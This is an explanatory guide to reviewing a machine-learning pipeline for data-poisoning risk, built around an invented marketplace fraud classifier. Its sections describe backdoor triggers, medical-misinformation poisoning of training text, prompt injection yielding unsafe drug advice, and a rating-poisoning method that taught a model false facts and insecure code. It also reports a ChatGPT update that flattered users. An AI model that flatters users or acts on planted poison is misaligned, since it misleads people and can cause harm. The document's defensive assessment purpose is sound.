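# Assessing a machine-learning pipeline for data-poisoning risk: ingestion, update frequency, provenance and access control

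## What data poisoning is and why assessors examine the pipeline

Data poisoning means deliberately adding, changing or removing training data so that the resulting machine-learning model misbehaves. A model learns its behaviour from examples, so a person who can alter the examples can alter the behaviour without touching the program. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008.

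An assessor can judge how exposed a deployed system is to data poisoning by testing the model or by examining the pipeline, the sequence of systems that collects data, prepares it, trains a model and releases it. The main argument for examining the pipeline as well is that testing catches the crudest form of poisoning but can miss the rest.

### How data reaches a deployed model

To build an email spam filter, for example, engineers gather a large number of messages, and people or programs label each one as spam or legitimate. The engineers set some of the labelled messages aside as a test set and give the rest, the training set, to a learning algorithm, which adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers agree with the labels as often as possible. If the model then sorts the unseen test messages well enough, the engineers assume it will do as well on future mail and release it.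 In *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) identify data gathering and learning as the stages where an attacker can get in.

Not every organisation does all of this in-house. Some download a model that somebody else has trained and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training briefly on a smaller dataset. Others send their data to an outside firm, which controls the whole of the training and returns a finished model. The customer can then do little more than check the model's accuracy.

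Training also continues after release. Spammers change their wording, the filter gets worse, and the team retrains it on recent mail, perhaps including messages that users have reported as spam. Vassilev and colleagues describe an industrial example. Software that monitors a plant's control systems for cyberattacks needs regular retraining on data from the running plant, because the plant's normal readings drift. An attacker who can imitate the signals of a corrupted sensor during retraining can train the detector to miss a real attack later.

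A channel is any route by which data from a given source reaches a training set, and a contributor is any person, account, company or program whose data can enter a channel. The spam filter has a channel for user reports and maybe another for a purchased collection of junk mail. A large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, has many more. Its developers scrape text from a wide range of sources for the first and longest stage of training, then add sample instructions with good answers and human judgements about which answers are better. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that organisations typically depend on crowd workers or open-source contributors for the instruction data, and that the difficulty of vetting it gives attackers an opportunity. Vetting is even harder when there is too much data for people to read. Vassilev and colleagues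 cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the internal numbers again) may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text.

### Indiscriminate poisoning, targeted poisoning and backdoors

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, sort poisoning attacks by what the attacker wants to go wrong.

In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker wants the model to make as many errors as possible. NIST calls this availability poisoning because it usually makes the model unusable. In the 2008 attack on spam filters, researchers wrote "spam" containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter came to associate ordinary words with spam and began to throw out good messages. A cruder method is to flip labels, so that pictures of dogs are labeled as parrots and pictures of parrots as dogs. Label flipping may require mislabeling a large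 share of the training data, which tends to attract attention.

Targeted poisoning causes errors on a few particular inputs, which the attacker does not need to alter when the model is used. The model still works for almost everyone. Cinà and colleagues give the example of a company that floods a customer with spam mentioning a rival's name. The customer's filter learns to treat the name as a sign of spam and sends the rival's genuine promotions to the junk folder, while other mail arrives as usual.

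A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. In an early demonstration, Gu and colleagues used a yellow sticker as the trigger, adding it to some training images of traffic signs and changing their labels. The trained classifier recognised ordinary stop signs, but it could report a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed-limit sign. The attacker has to get data into training and later present the trigger to the deployed model, but can then cause the error on any input that can carry the trigger.

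Careful labelling helps, but it can't prevent all poisoning because some attackers never touch the labels. In malware detection, for instance, anyone can submit files to certain threat-intelligence platforms, and antivirus software then labels them, so an attacker can control the files without controlling the labels. Vassilev and colleagues call this clean-label poisoning and consider it a realistic threat, although clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples than backdoors that also change the labels.

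### Evasion and prompt injection

Evasion attacks produce symptoms similar to those of data poisoning but need different remedies. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input at the time of use so that an otherwise sound model gets it wrong. Evasion and backdoor attacks can both involve stickers on stop signs, which causes some confusion. For evasion, the attacker studies the model and designs a sticker that exploits a weakness the model already has. In a backdoor attack, the sticker can be quite plain because the poisoned data taught the model to react to it. A model trained without the attacker's images would have no special reaction to a plain yellow sticker.

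In a prompt injection attack, the attacker puts instructions into text that a language model will read, such as a web page or a document, and the model follows them as though they came from the application's designer or its user. The attack changes neither the training data nor the model. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) reports 216 simulated conversations between patients and commercial models, in which injected instructions succeeded in 94.4% of trials. Some of the resulting advice recommended drugs that are unsafe in pregnancy, such as thalidomide. Assessors inspecting the training pipeline would find nothing to explain this serious failure.

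Poisoning is harder to separate from attacks on a deployed model when a company saves conversations and trains on them. A hostile message that does no damage when sent may still end up in a later training set, where it counts as poisoning. An assessor therefore has to ask what happens to inputs after the model has answered them.

### What tests of the finished model miss

Vassilev and colleagues say that testing with standard measures such as accuracy usually reveals indiscriminate poisoning, because the damage is large. They add that a team would rather find the poisoning before training than after.

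Targeted poisoning, by contrast, can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. Suppose that the spam filter sorts 98% of 10,000 test messages correctly and that 3 of the 10,000 come from the rival in the example above. If the attack sends all 3 to the junk folder, accuracy falls by 0.03 percentage points. The standard error from the random choice of test messages is about 0.14 points, so the drop can't be distinguished from chance variation.

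A backdoor may not lower test accuracy at all. Ordinary test data will almost never contain the trigger, and without it a test set, however large, can't show whether the model has a backdoor.

Testers can search for triggers, and some tools look for a small pattern that reliably changes a model's answers. According to Vassilev and colleagues, though, such tools generally assume a fixed pattern, and newer triggers vary from input to input or depend on meaning. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists particular words, whole sentences and even writing styles among the triggers for text. Work by Khaddaj and colleagues, summarised in the NIST catalogue, also showed that without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. For example, if every message with a certain newsletter footer is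 legitimate, a good filter should learn that. The learning algorithm would treat a phrase that an attacker planted in a few hundred messages labelled legitimate the same way. Khaddaj and colleagues could identify the poisoned samples once they assumed that the backdoor was the strongest feature in the data, but an attacker's backdoor need not be the strongest.

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of text for training language models. They replaced a small part of the training tokens with medical misinformation and compared the resulting models with models trained on the uncorrupted text. TechSpot reported that the team worked on three medical fields, including general medicine and neurosurgery. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens, or one in every 100,000, was enough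 to make the models more likely to repeat medical errors. Yet the poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on the open-source benchmarks routinely used to evaluate medical language models. The team had not expected this, according to NYU Langone, the New York health system that presented the work to physicians. It may be because a fixed set of questions rarely covers the particular falsehoods that an attacker has planted.

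As a remedy, Alber and colleagues also tried checking the models' statements against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful content, with an F1 score (a combined measure of how much a check catches and how often its alarms are right) of 85.7%. These figures imply that about one alarm in five was false. This is a decent result for a hospital that wants to screen answers, but the check needs a reliable database of facts, which most applications lack, and it leaves the poisoned model in service.

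Although 0.001% is a tiny share, it would be 110 million tokens out of 11 trillion, which is a lot of text for an outsider to plant. Alber and colleagues also simulated the attack, so they did not have to get their misinformation past any developer's collection process. There is some evidence that outsiders can do so. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a paper from October 2026, cites findings that poisoned content can enter realistic web-crawl pipelines and that behaviour planted in the first stage of training can survive two common forms of later training. A benchmark score cannot establish whether anyone could do this to a particular system, because that depends on how the system collects, filters and reuses its data.

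### What a pipeline review asks

Vassilev and colleagues regard poisoning as difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. In the cases they document, the operators had in effect given the public that control. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016, and the company took it down within 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted variants of a ransomware family through a popular virus-sharing platform, which led VirusTotal to misclassify that family. These attackers didn't need to break in, because they used channels open to anyone and counted on the operator to update the model with whatever arrived.

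An assessor can look for those conditions before an attacker does. The review comes down to five questions:

- Does the model learn from unverified inputs? An input is unverified if it enters training without a check of its source or content that could have rejected it. A check that only logs a warning does not count.
- Who can supply such inputs? A form that is open to any free account carries more risk than a feed from one contracted laboratory, even when the two deliver the same kind of data.
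- How soon do the inputs take effect? This depends on the update interval, the time between one release of the model and the next, and on whether each new model has to pass a release gate, a check that can stop it from replacing the deployed one. Tay had an interval of practically zero.
- Can the team trace them? Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and what was done to it. A team that discovers a backdoor and has no such record may be unable to tell which data to remove, or which earlier releases learned from the same data.
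- Who inside can change them? Write access is permission to change stored data, labels, pipeline code or model files. An employee or a stolen account with access to the model files can skip the data and alter the model itself, an attack that NIST calls model poisoning.

Much of the defence against data poisoning is ordinary computer security. Cinà and colleagues recommend access control, system monitoring and audit trails, all drawn from long-established security principles. Government guidance such as *AI Data Security*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA released with the National Security Agency, the FBI and international partners, treats data protection as a task for every phase of a system's life.

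Threat models, audits and red-team exercises are different things, though people who commission this kind of work sometimes use the terms interchangeably. A threat model is a written set of assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. It might describe a rival firm with a hundred free email accounts and no inside knowledge. An audit compares what an organisation does with a stated requirement, such as whether the owner of the spam filter enforces its own limit on reports per account. A red-team exercise is a structured attempt to find flaws, often using an attacker's methods. Testers might file harmless reports, with the owner's written permission, to see whether the limit holds.

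## Setting the scope and structure of the review

Usually no one person in an organisation can answer all five questions. The engineer who wrote the retraining job may not know who can file a user report, and the team that runs the report form may not know that the reports are used to train a model. A sensible order of work is to get permission, assemble a team, request documents, draw the data flow, interview the people who run the pipeline, check the settings of the live system, run tests and write the report. The quicker steps come early because they can reduce the work in the slower ones. For example, an hour spent drawing the data flow can show that a week of testing would achieve nothing.

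### The example: a marketplace's fraud classifier

Take an invented online marketplace that uses a classifier to spot fraudulent listings. Every night it retrains the classifier on labelled records, each consisting of a listing and a label that marks it as fraudulent or genuine. The training window, the span of past data that each retraining uses, is seven days. Records reach the training set through three channels:

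| Channel | Records a day | Share | Records in a seven-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| User reports | 16,000 | 80% | 112,000 |
| Moderators | 3,000 | 15% | 21,000 |
| Purchased feed | 1,000 | 5% | 7,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 100% | 140,000 |

Each account may file 10 reports a day. Moderators are people who examine listings for the marketplace, and the feed is a stream of labelled listings that the marketplace buys from another company. A record that arrives on a Monday is used in seven retrainings and then drops out of the training data.

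### Permission, people and documents

The permission should be in writing and come from somebody with authority over the system. It should list the systems the assessors may examine, the tests they may run, the dates and a person who can stop the work. A false report could get an honest seller's listing taken down, so the testers should report only listings they created themselves. They may also submit marker records, which are harmless, uniquely identifiable records that show how far a submission travels. A marker could enter the model the same night and stay for a week, so somebody has to be responsible for removing it. Any test that trains on deliberately altered data should run on an isolated copy. The marketplace can't authorise tests on the feed supplier's computers, because it doesn't own them.

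It is easy to set the scope too narrowly. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), Microsoft's guidance for security design reviews, includes the training data stores and the systems that host them. For the marketplace, the review should begin earlier, at the report form. The form may belong to a customer-service team and contain no machine learning, but leaving it out would remove 80% of the training data from the review. A written scope also keeps the review from becoming too broad. NVIDIA reports that its AI red team uses one to keep assessors out of systems that have nothing to do with machine learning.

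The assessors also need to know who is responsible for what. The *AI Security Overview* in the AI Exchange, a community reference from the software-security nonprofit OWASP, recommends deciding this separately for each component, because one product may combine a rented model with models the company trained itself. The marketplace trains its own classifier, so it is responsible for the data, the pipeline and the decision to release each model.

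Microsoft's AI security risk assessment advises organisations without a working security programme to build one before they start on AI. This is good advice, because some poisoning risks can be found without a specialist. For example, if all the engineers share one administrator password, any of them can change the labels.

The team should include a security engineer, a data scientist and the pipeline owner. Marshall and colleagues observe that security engineers and data scientists typically have different skills, and they wrote their questions so that the two could talk without learning each other's jobs. NVIDIA prefers to put both professions on the same team or on neighbouring ones. The security engineer can find out how many people have write access to the stored records, while the data scientist can judge what effect a few hundred altered labels would have. The pipeline owner knows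 what actually runs each night, including any undocumented quick fixes. Because the review covers the owner's own work, the owner should supply facts and leave the judgements to the other two.

The team can then request existing diagrams, the list of approved data sources, the feed contract, the retraining schedule, logs of dataset and model versions, the criteria for releasing a new model, the list of accounts with write access and reports on past incidents. Microsoft expects organisations to maintain a list of trusted sources and to document any untrusted source that management approves. If the marketplace has no such list, that is a finding, and the assessors will have to compile one.

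### Drawing the data flow

A data-flow diagram shows where data comes from, which programs handle it and where it goes next. The assessors add trust boundaries, lines that mark where data passes between parties the organisation trusts to different degrees. On the marketplace's diagram, arrows run from users, moderators and the feed supplier to a store of labelled records, then to the nightly training job, the store of finished models and the live classifier. User reports cross a boundary between the public and the company, and the feed crosses another between the supplier and the company. If an outside firm employs the moderators, their labels cross a boundary too. At each crossing, the assessors ask which check could reject the data.

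Reviewers can answer some questions directly from the data-flow diagram. Adam Shostack, a threat-modelling specialist, reviewed Microsoft's 2019 questions in *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He pointed out that "Are you training from user-supplied inputs?" amounts to asking whether the team drew a data-flow diagram that included its training data. The same is true of the questions about who contributes data and which outside companies provide it, because a complete diagram has an arrow for each contributor and company.

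Shostack also showed how a diagram can correct a mistake. Microsoft had described an attack in which someone adds noise to an X-ray image to change a model's prediction, and had classified it as needing no special privileges. When Shostack sketched such a system, he saw that the attacker would need write access to the clinic's image store to put the altered image back.

However, an ordinary diagram doesn't show how much data moves or when. The arrow for user reports looks the same whether it carries 16 records a day or 16,000, and whether training runs every night or once a year. The assessors should therefore write the daily volume beside each arrow and the schedule beside each program. OWASP suggests assigning an owner or supplier to every model, dataset and tool on the diagram. If the program that imports the purchased feed has no owner, changes to it may go unnoticed.

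Diagrams can also generate more threats than reviewers have time to examine. Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, a post on a security blog, works through a small image classifier called Husky AI. A Microsoft tool generated 96 threats from the system's diagram, and the blogger ended up with nine machine-learning threats worth building attacks for. The full list includes users uploading mislabelled images only for completeness. It marks that threat as not applicable because Husky AI doesn't learn from uploads, whereas the same threat would be near the top of the marketplace's list.

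### Comparing the published question sets

When Microsoft surveyed 28 organisations, 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. There is now a fair amount of published guidance, and assessors can base their interview questions on it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Principles for the security of machine learning* in 2022 and later updated it as *Machine learning principles*, which DataGuidance, a regulatory news service, dates to May 2024. The table compares four of the published sets of guidance on the five questions of a pipeline review.

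| Question | Marshall and colleagues | Microsoft risk assessment | OWASP overview | NCSC, including the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model learn from unverified inputs? | Do user-supplied inputs enter training, and how does the team validate them? | Use trusted sources; get management approval for others | Who trains the model? | Filter data that the system collects during use |
| Who can supply them? | Who can contribute? | Limit dataset access for staff and contractors | What could an attacker gain? | Trusted users only, or anyone? |
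| How soon do they take effect? | No question | Give each retrained model a version number | Retest after a change | Treat each retrained model as new |
| Can the team trace them? | Could the team find where a problem entered the data? | Trace each model to its data and keep a full copy | Version the system's parts together | Record changes and be able to roll back |
| Who inside can change them? | Does the team control additions, updates and deletions? | Restrict and audit access; fingerprint the datasets | Give every artifact an owner | Restrict access and log changes |

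Marshall and colleagues offer the best set of questions for interviews. They tell reviewers to assume that an attacker has already compromised both the data and its provider, and they ask, "Who can contribute to the data sets you're training from?" They also ask how the team would attack its own data sources to harm a competitor, which is a good way to get engineers talking. They don't ask how often the model retrains, which is a serious omission. If anyone with an account can contribute data, that is much more worrying for a model that retrains every night than for one that retrains once a year after a month of checks.

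Shostack also complained that so many review questions might suggest that threat modelling happens at the end of a project, just before launch. He reworded several of them for earlier use ("Will you be training from user-supplied inputs?") and added one about how the team will bring in each new data source. The reworded questions come too late for a deployed system, but the added one is still useful because the marketplace could buy a second feed the week after the review.

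Microsoft's risk assessment suits an audit better than an interview. Each entry has a control (the practice to follow), a threat statement (what could happen without it) and guidance on implementing the control. In the entry on data sources, for example, the control is to use trusted sources, and the threat statement concerns data from untrusted ones. The guidance adds that a team should not automatically trust data that a live model has received, and should treat it as new data if training on it. An assessor can compare the marketplace's practice with each entry and record the gaps. Microsoft also suggests severity ratings.

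The format needs careful reading, though, because the control listed under model versioning, "Models are continuously retrained as new training data flows into training pipelines", describes a system rather than a safeguard. The threat is that nobody can find the model involved after an incident, and the guidance is to number every version. An assessor who copied the control into a checklist would pass the marketplace for retraining every night, even though nightly retraining is a reason to look harder. The guidance on access also leaves out the marketplace's users. It covers people with accounts on the company's datasets, but these users can add 16,000 records a day without such an account.

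The OWASP overview has a decision tree for working out which threats apply, and for poisoning it branches on who trains the model. Under the tree, an organisation that trains its own model should consider poisoning in its development environment and poisoned data from third parties. A user who files false reports through the official form doesn't fit either description well. If the marketplace followed the tree literally, it could inspect its servers and purchased feed but overlook user reports, its largest channel.

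For the testing stage, OWASP also publishes an AI Testing Guide, which it lists as an incubator project. Version 1 contains 32 tests: 14 of applications, 7 of models, 6 of infrastructure and 5 of data. The grouping can mislead, because none of the five data tests has poisoning in its title. The test for poisoned training sets is in the model group, and those for fine-tuning poisoning and supply-chain tampering are in the infrastructure group. For an audit against technical requirements, OWASP instead recommends its AI Security Verification Standard, a checklist with three levels of verification.

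NVIDIA's framework helps organise the work, and the company says it does not prescribe processes. It lists eight stages in a model's life, from the first idea to retirement, and four kinds of assessment: reconnaissance, technical vulnerabilities, model vulnerabilities (which include poisoning), and harm and abuse. Assessors can use the list of stages to check that they haven't missed any. NVIDIA also provides scenarios for discussion. In one, somebody has left a storage area with production models open to the public, and an intruder has changed files in it. The team must work out who is responsible for the models and whether that person would know about the change. People often admit a gap more readily when discussing a scenario than when asked directly about their own controls.

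The NCSC says in both versions that its principles are not a checklist or a way to grade a system, and a machine-learning specialist told Tech Monitor that they were "vague" on the details. Even so, the 2022 version handles models that keep learning after release better than either Microsoft set. The NCSC includes in this group any system whose behaviour changes with data collected during operation, so the marketplace's classifier qualifies. It asks whether new data comes from trusted users or from anyone at all, and it warns that a retrained model may give quite different results from the previous one. The update adds that an organisation should vet labellers in proportion to the harm that wrong labels could do or, where vetting isn't feasible, limit any one labeller's influence. The marketplace should ask whether it does either for its moderators.

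The sources differ on how often to repeat the review. Microsoft suggests doing its assessment annually or bi-annually. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance*, the NCSC holds that security needs reassessment with every new model version, perhaps several times a day. The marketplace would release 365 models between annual reviews, too many for any team to review individually. It is more practical for people to review the pipeline once a year and whenever a channel changes, and for automated checks to cover each night's model.

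OWASP's *AI security testing* uses "model poisoning" for manipulation of the data, the pipeline, the model or its supply chain, whereas NIST uses the term for direct changes to the model. An engineer who says the company has dealt with model poisoning may therefore mean only that it has locked down the model files. Agreeing on definitions before the first interview helps prevent this confusion.

For the marketplace, the assessors could reasonably use Marshall and colleagues' questions for the interviews, Microsoft's format for recording the gaps, and the NCSC's advice for the nightly retraining. They should also ask how many records one contributor can supply and how long a record takes to affect the live model.

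### Grading the evidence

People interviewed about a system may be wrong about it, so the assessors should record the evidence for each answer as well as the answer itself. Four grades of evidence are enough: a statement, a document, an observed configuration and a passed test.

Suppose a reviewer wants to check whether the marketplace stops an account from filing more than 10 reports a day. In an interview, the pipeline owner says it does. That is a statement, and the owner may be remembering what the team intended to build. The design document for the report form gives the same limit, which raises the evidence from a statement to a document. But the document could be two years old, and somebody may have changed the software since.

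The security engineer then opens the live settings of the reporting service, finds the daily limit set to 10, and notes the date and software version. The assessors have now seen the configuration, but the setting may apply to the website and not the mobile app, or the software may not enforce it. Finally, the testers file 11 reports from a test account against their own listings. The limit passes this test because the service rejects the eleventh report and only 10 reach the store of labelled records.

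Even this result covers only one account, one route and one day, so the testers should repeat the test on every route in the diagram. OWASP recommends recording the model version, configuration and operating conditions with each result, because a later change to any of them can make the result out of date. If the grades conflict, for example because the document gives a limit of 10 but the live setting is 50, the assessors should use the live setting and report the discrepancy.

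The Husky AI threat model has a good example of moving up the grades. The system's builder says it holds uploaded images briefly in memory and never saves them to disk, so the threat list marks their theft as "considered mitigated". The same entry still proposes testing this by getting into the machine and checking whether images have ended up in a temporary folder.

If the pipeline owner says that there is no limit on reports, the assessors can normally accept the statement without testing it, since people rarely invent weaknesses in their own systems. Reassuring answers need more proof, especially when they concern a large channel. For the purchased feed, a document may be the best evidence available, because the supplier is unlikely to open its systems to a customer. In such cases, OWASP advises writing the control into the supplier's requirements and checking the evidence the supplier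 provides.

The grades measure how sure the assessors are of a fact, not whether that fact makes the pipeline safe. A passed test establishes that the limit is 10 reports a day, but 10 could still be too many if an attacker can open accounts freely. The report should show each answer with its grade and mark any question that nobody could answer as unanswered.

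## Finding out whether the model learns from unverified inputs

The owner of a pipeline can usually name most of the data that goes into the model. The rest may come from an undocumented quick fix, or from a team that doesn't know about the training job. The assessors therefore need a list of input channels that doesn't depend on anyone's memory, and the best place to start is the files the training job actually reads.

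### Working backwards from the training job

The assessors start with the training run that produced the model now in service. The run's settings and logs should show every file, table and web address it opened. The assessors identify the program that wrote each one, then trace that program's inputs in the same way until they reach a person, another company or a public website. Each path from one of these sources to the model is a channel. Working forwards from the known sources is quicker, but it finds only the channels that somebody already knows about.

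Counting the records in each channel is also useful, because the counts should add up to the whole training set. At the marketplace, the total matches what the owner said, and so do the counts for user reports and the purchased feed. But of the 21,000 records in the moderators' channel, 2,800 carry a program's name instead of a moderator's. The program closes any listing that has waited in the moderators' queue for 48 hours and copies the classifier's verdict as the label. The customer-service team wrote it to clear a backlog, and the pipeline owner didn't know about it. As a result, the classifier trains on its own verdicts for 400 records a day. If it passes a scam and no moderator reviews the listing in time, the scam enters the training set labeled as a genuine listing.

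The search also reveals contributors the owner hadn't counted. When a user reports a listing, the training data receives the user's label along with text the seller wrote. A fraudster can therefore add text to the training data without filing a report.

Sometimes the assessors can't explain where a batch of records came from. Microsoft advises taking a model out of production if it learned from untracked data, until the team can match it with a known dataset. For the marketplace this would mean running without a fraud classifier, so going back to the last traceable version would be more practical.

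### Channels that owners often miss

An engineer may truthfully say that a model doesn't train on user ratings even though the ratings affect what it trains on. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper about a commercial chatbot, describes models built to predict whether a user would give a response a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. The predictions were a poor target for direct training, partly because users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the bot was flattering them and saying goodnight. The team instead used the predictions to help rank candidate responses. This kind of ranking determines which responses the model learns from, so the ratings still affect training. A better question for the engineer is whether ratings influence what enters the training set.

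Usage logs can supply labels without anyone pressing a rating button. A developer might treat "no, that's wrong" in a chat as a correction, or a click on a search result as a sign that the result was good. Even honest users give unreliable labels this way. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports, from a manual inspection of chat logs, that people tended to praise a model for going along with inadequate requests. Users can also falsify feedback deliberately. OWASP's *Development-time threats* gives the example of fake accounts that post positive reviews so that a system will recommend certain products more often, and faking a click takes even less effort than faking a review.

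Model outputs can also become training data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes fine-tuning ChatGPT's models on ideal responses written by humans or by existing models. When existing models write the responses, their faults may carry over to the new model.

Purchased feeds and scraped pages can supply bad data even when their source has been approved. Marshall and colleagues describe a company that scrapes oil-futures data from a well-known, trusted website. Somebody then breaks into the website, and the company's model cannot detect that the data has changed. Marshall and colleagues suggest asking whether a feed's supplier could report such a compromise to its customers. Scraped datasets can also change when they are stored as lists of web addresses. OWASP gives the example of LAION-400M, an image collection in which the pictures can change while the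 list of addresses stays the same. The inventory should therefore record what the job downloaded and when, as well as the address.

Evaluation data belongs in the inventory even though the model doesn't learn from it directly. An attacker who can alter the test set may be able to get a damaged model through its checks. Evaluation can also fail without an attacker. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. Its training used a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes probably made the problem worse, along with several other changes. Before release, OpenAI had also tested the model on a small number of users and measured the same kind of ratings, among other things. The results looked good, and OpenAI launched the update despite some expert testers' doubts. It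 began a full rollback four days after the rollout started.

Here, the same kind of feedback helped train and grade the model. The marketplace could make the same mistake if it drew its test set at random from the nightly records, because 80% of the "correct" answers would then come from user reports.

### What could reject a record

For every channel, the assessors ask what check could reject a record, whether a failed check blocks the record or is only logged, and who looks at the rejected records.

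People often name checks that couldn't stop a poisoned record. A format check rejects a record with a missing date but accepts a false label in the right format. Managers approve a supplier once, before most of the records exist. A virus scan protects the server but doesn't check whether a label is true.

If a check has rejected nothing for a year, somebody may have switched it off. A sudden rise in rejected inputs could be an early sign of an attack, but if nobody reads them, an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. Asking to see last week's rejected inputs is a quick way to find out whether anyone reads them.

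Microsoft's guidance is to treat inference data, the inputs that a deployed model receives, as new data. That would mean validating and reviewing it before use, recording its source, and assigning someone responsible for it. The data needs these steps even if it is already inside the company and has passed the live service's checks, because those checks had a different purpose, and a listing that is safe to display isn't necessarily a good example to learn from.

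The marketplace's inventory then looks like this:

| Channel | Records a day | What could reject a record? | Who sees the rejects? | Verified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User reports | 16,000 | Only the limit of 10 per account | Nobody | No |
| Moderators' decisions | 2,600 | Company login | Security team | Source only |
| Automatic closures | 400 | Nothing | There are none | No |
| Purchased feed | 1,000 | Supplier's login and a format check | Nobody | Source only |

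The daily limit on user reports blocks some records without checking their source or content, so even the tenth false report of the day gets in. In all, 16,400 of the 20,000 daily records, or 82%, are unverified. The other 18% may also be unsafe, since records from a dishonest moderator or a supplier with a compromised system would pass a check on the source alone. The automatic closures are the easiest to fix, because the team can leave them out of training and lose only 2% of its data.

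### Following a marker record through the pipeline

Logs and settings show how records should travel. A marker record shows how one did travel. The test has five steps.

1. Agree the limits. The written permission for the review should also cover the number of markers, the routes and the test accounts, and settle whether a marker may reach the live model. The marketplace can avoid this by pausing the nightly job after it has chosen its records and before it starts training.
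2. Submit a different marker through each route. For the marketplace, each marker is a listing that the testers created, containing a made-up word that appears nowhere else. The word should be plain lower-case letters, because many pipelines strip out capitals and punctuation. The testers report one listing through the website and another through the mobile app, ask a moderator to label a third, and leave a fourth in the queue for 48 hours. The feed supplier may agree to include a fifth. If it refuses, the testers can insert the marker at the import program, though this tests only the marketplace's half of the channel.
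3. Search the raw storage, where records first arrive, and note when each marker appears.
4. Search the prepared set (the records after cleaning) and the training manifest, which lists the records a particular run will use. It helps to place one extra marker directly in a copy of the prepared set. If the search can't find that one, the search is at fault.
5. Delete the markers from all these places and from the live site, then search the next night's manifest to make sure they have gone. Backups need attention as well, because a later restore could bring the markers back.

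If a marker reaches raw storage but not the prepared set, some rule removed it, and the assessors should find out which one. A marker in the manifest shows that an outsider's record reached training by that route, but not that such records could do any damage.

A missing marker proves much less than a found one. A filter may have dropped the record because it contained a nonsense word, which real poison wouldn't contain. The record may be waiting for a later batch, or the pipeline may have changed the word before storing it. The record may also have been left out by sampling. If a pipeline trains on a random tenth of its records, a single marker will be missing nine times out of ten even with no checks. The chance that *n* markers are all missing is 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 5% only at 29 markers. At 10 reports a day for each account, the testers would need three accounts for one day or one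 account for three days. A negative result can establish at most that these records, sent by these routes on these dates, did not reach training.

### What false ratings can teach a model

Owners tend to regard rating buttons as low-risk because a user can approve or disapprove of an answer but can't write it, and is only one of many users. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether these limits are enough protection in *LLM Hypnosis*.

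The attacker is an ordinary user who chooses the prompt and the rating, while the model writes every response. To get a false response to reward, the attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give one of two sentences depending on the result. One falsely says that a wag is an animal from the African jungle, and the other says that no such species exists. The attacker gives a thumbs-up when the model responds with the false sentence.

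The coin flip matters because of how the training works. The team mainly used a method called KTO, which learns from single ratings. For each rated answer it calculates

r = log(p_new / p_old),

where p_old is the probability that the original model would give the answer and p_new is the probability under the model in training. A thumbs-up pushes r up and a thumbs-down pushes it down. If the model would almost never give the false answer, the attacker has nothing to approve. If it would nearly always give it, approval has little left to change. An answer that comes up about half the time avoids both problems.

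The team trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on feedback logs they built themselves, and did not attack a live service. The logs had 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned and the rest taken from a public dataset of ordinary ratings. The team cross-checked the results on a similar model, Qwen 2.5-7B. After training, they asked about wags without the coin flip.

| Test after training with KTO | Share of false or insecure answers |
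|---|---|
| Wag, multiple choice, before the attack | 5% |
| Wag, multiple choice, coin-flip prompts | 51% |
| Wag, multiple choice, coin-flip prompts with the question added | 65% |
| Insecure code, open-ended tasks | 60% |

Scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed. In a separate experiment with false financial news, the model gave the false answer 73% of the time with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, compared with 34% without poisoning. An owner therefore can't assume that honest ratings will outweigh false ones.

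The results were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 examples, as many as 40% of them poisoned, it went back to its original answers about wags and financial news. A preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000 got false content into only 16% of open answers. The attack also did worse with DPO, a method that learns from pairs of answers, with reported rates of 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open questions. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to those under KTO, which seems to overstate them.

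Insecure code is the most worrying result. The model could already write code that switches off a security check when connecting to a website, and the ratings only had to make it do so more often. It seems to be easier to reinforce an existing bad behaviour than to teach a new fact. The study doesn't show that anyone could do this to a commercial chatbot, whose owner may filter or limit ratings in ways the team couldn't test. But it does give assessors reason to ask the owner whether the training record includes the prompt as well as the rating, whether any filter removes exchanges in which the user dictated the answer, and how many ratings one account can contribute, since that affects what an attack would cost.

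### What is known about Tay

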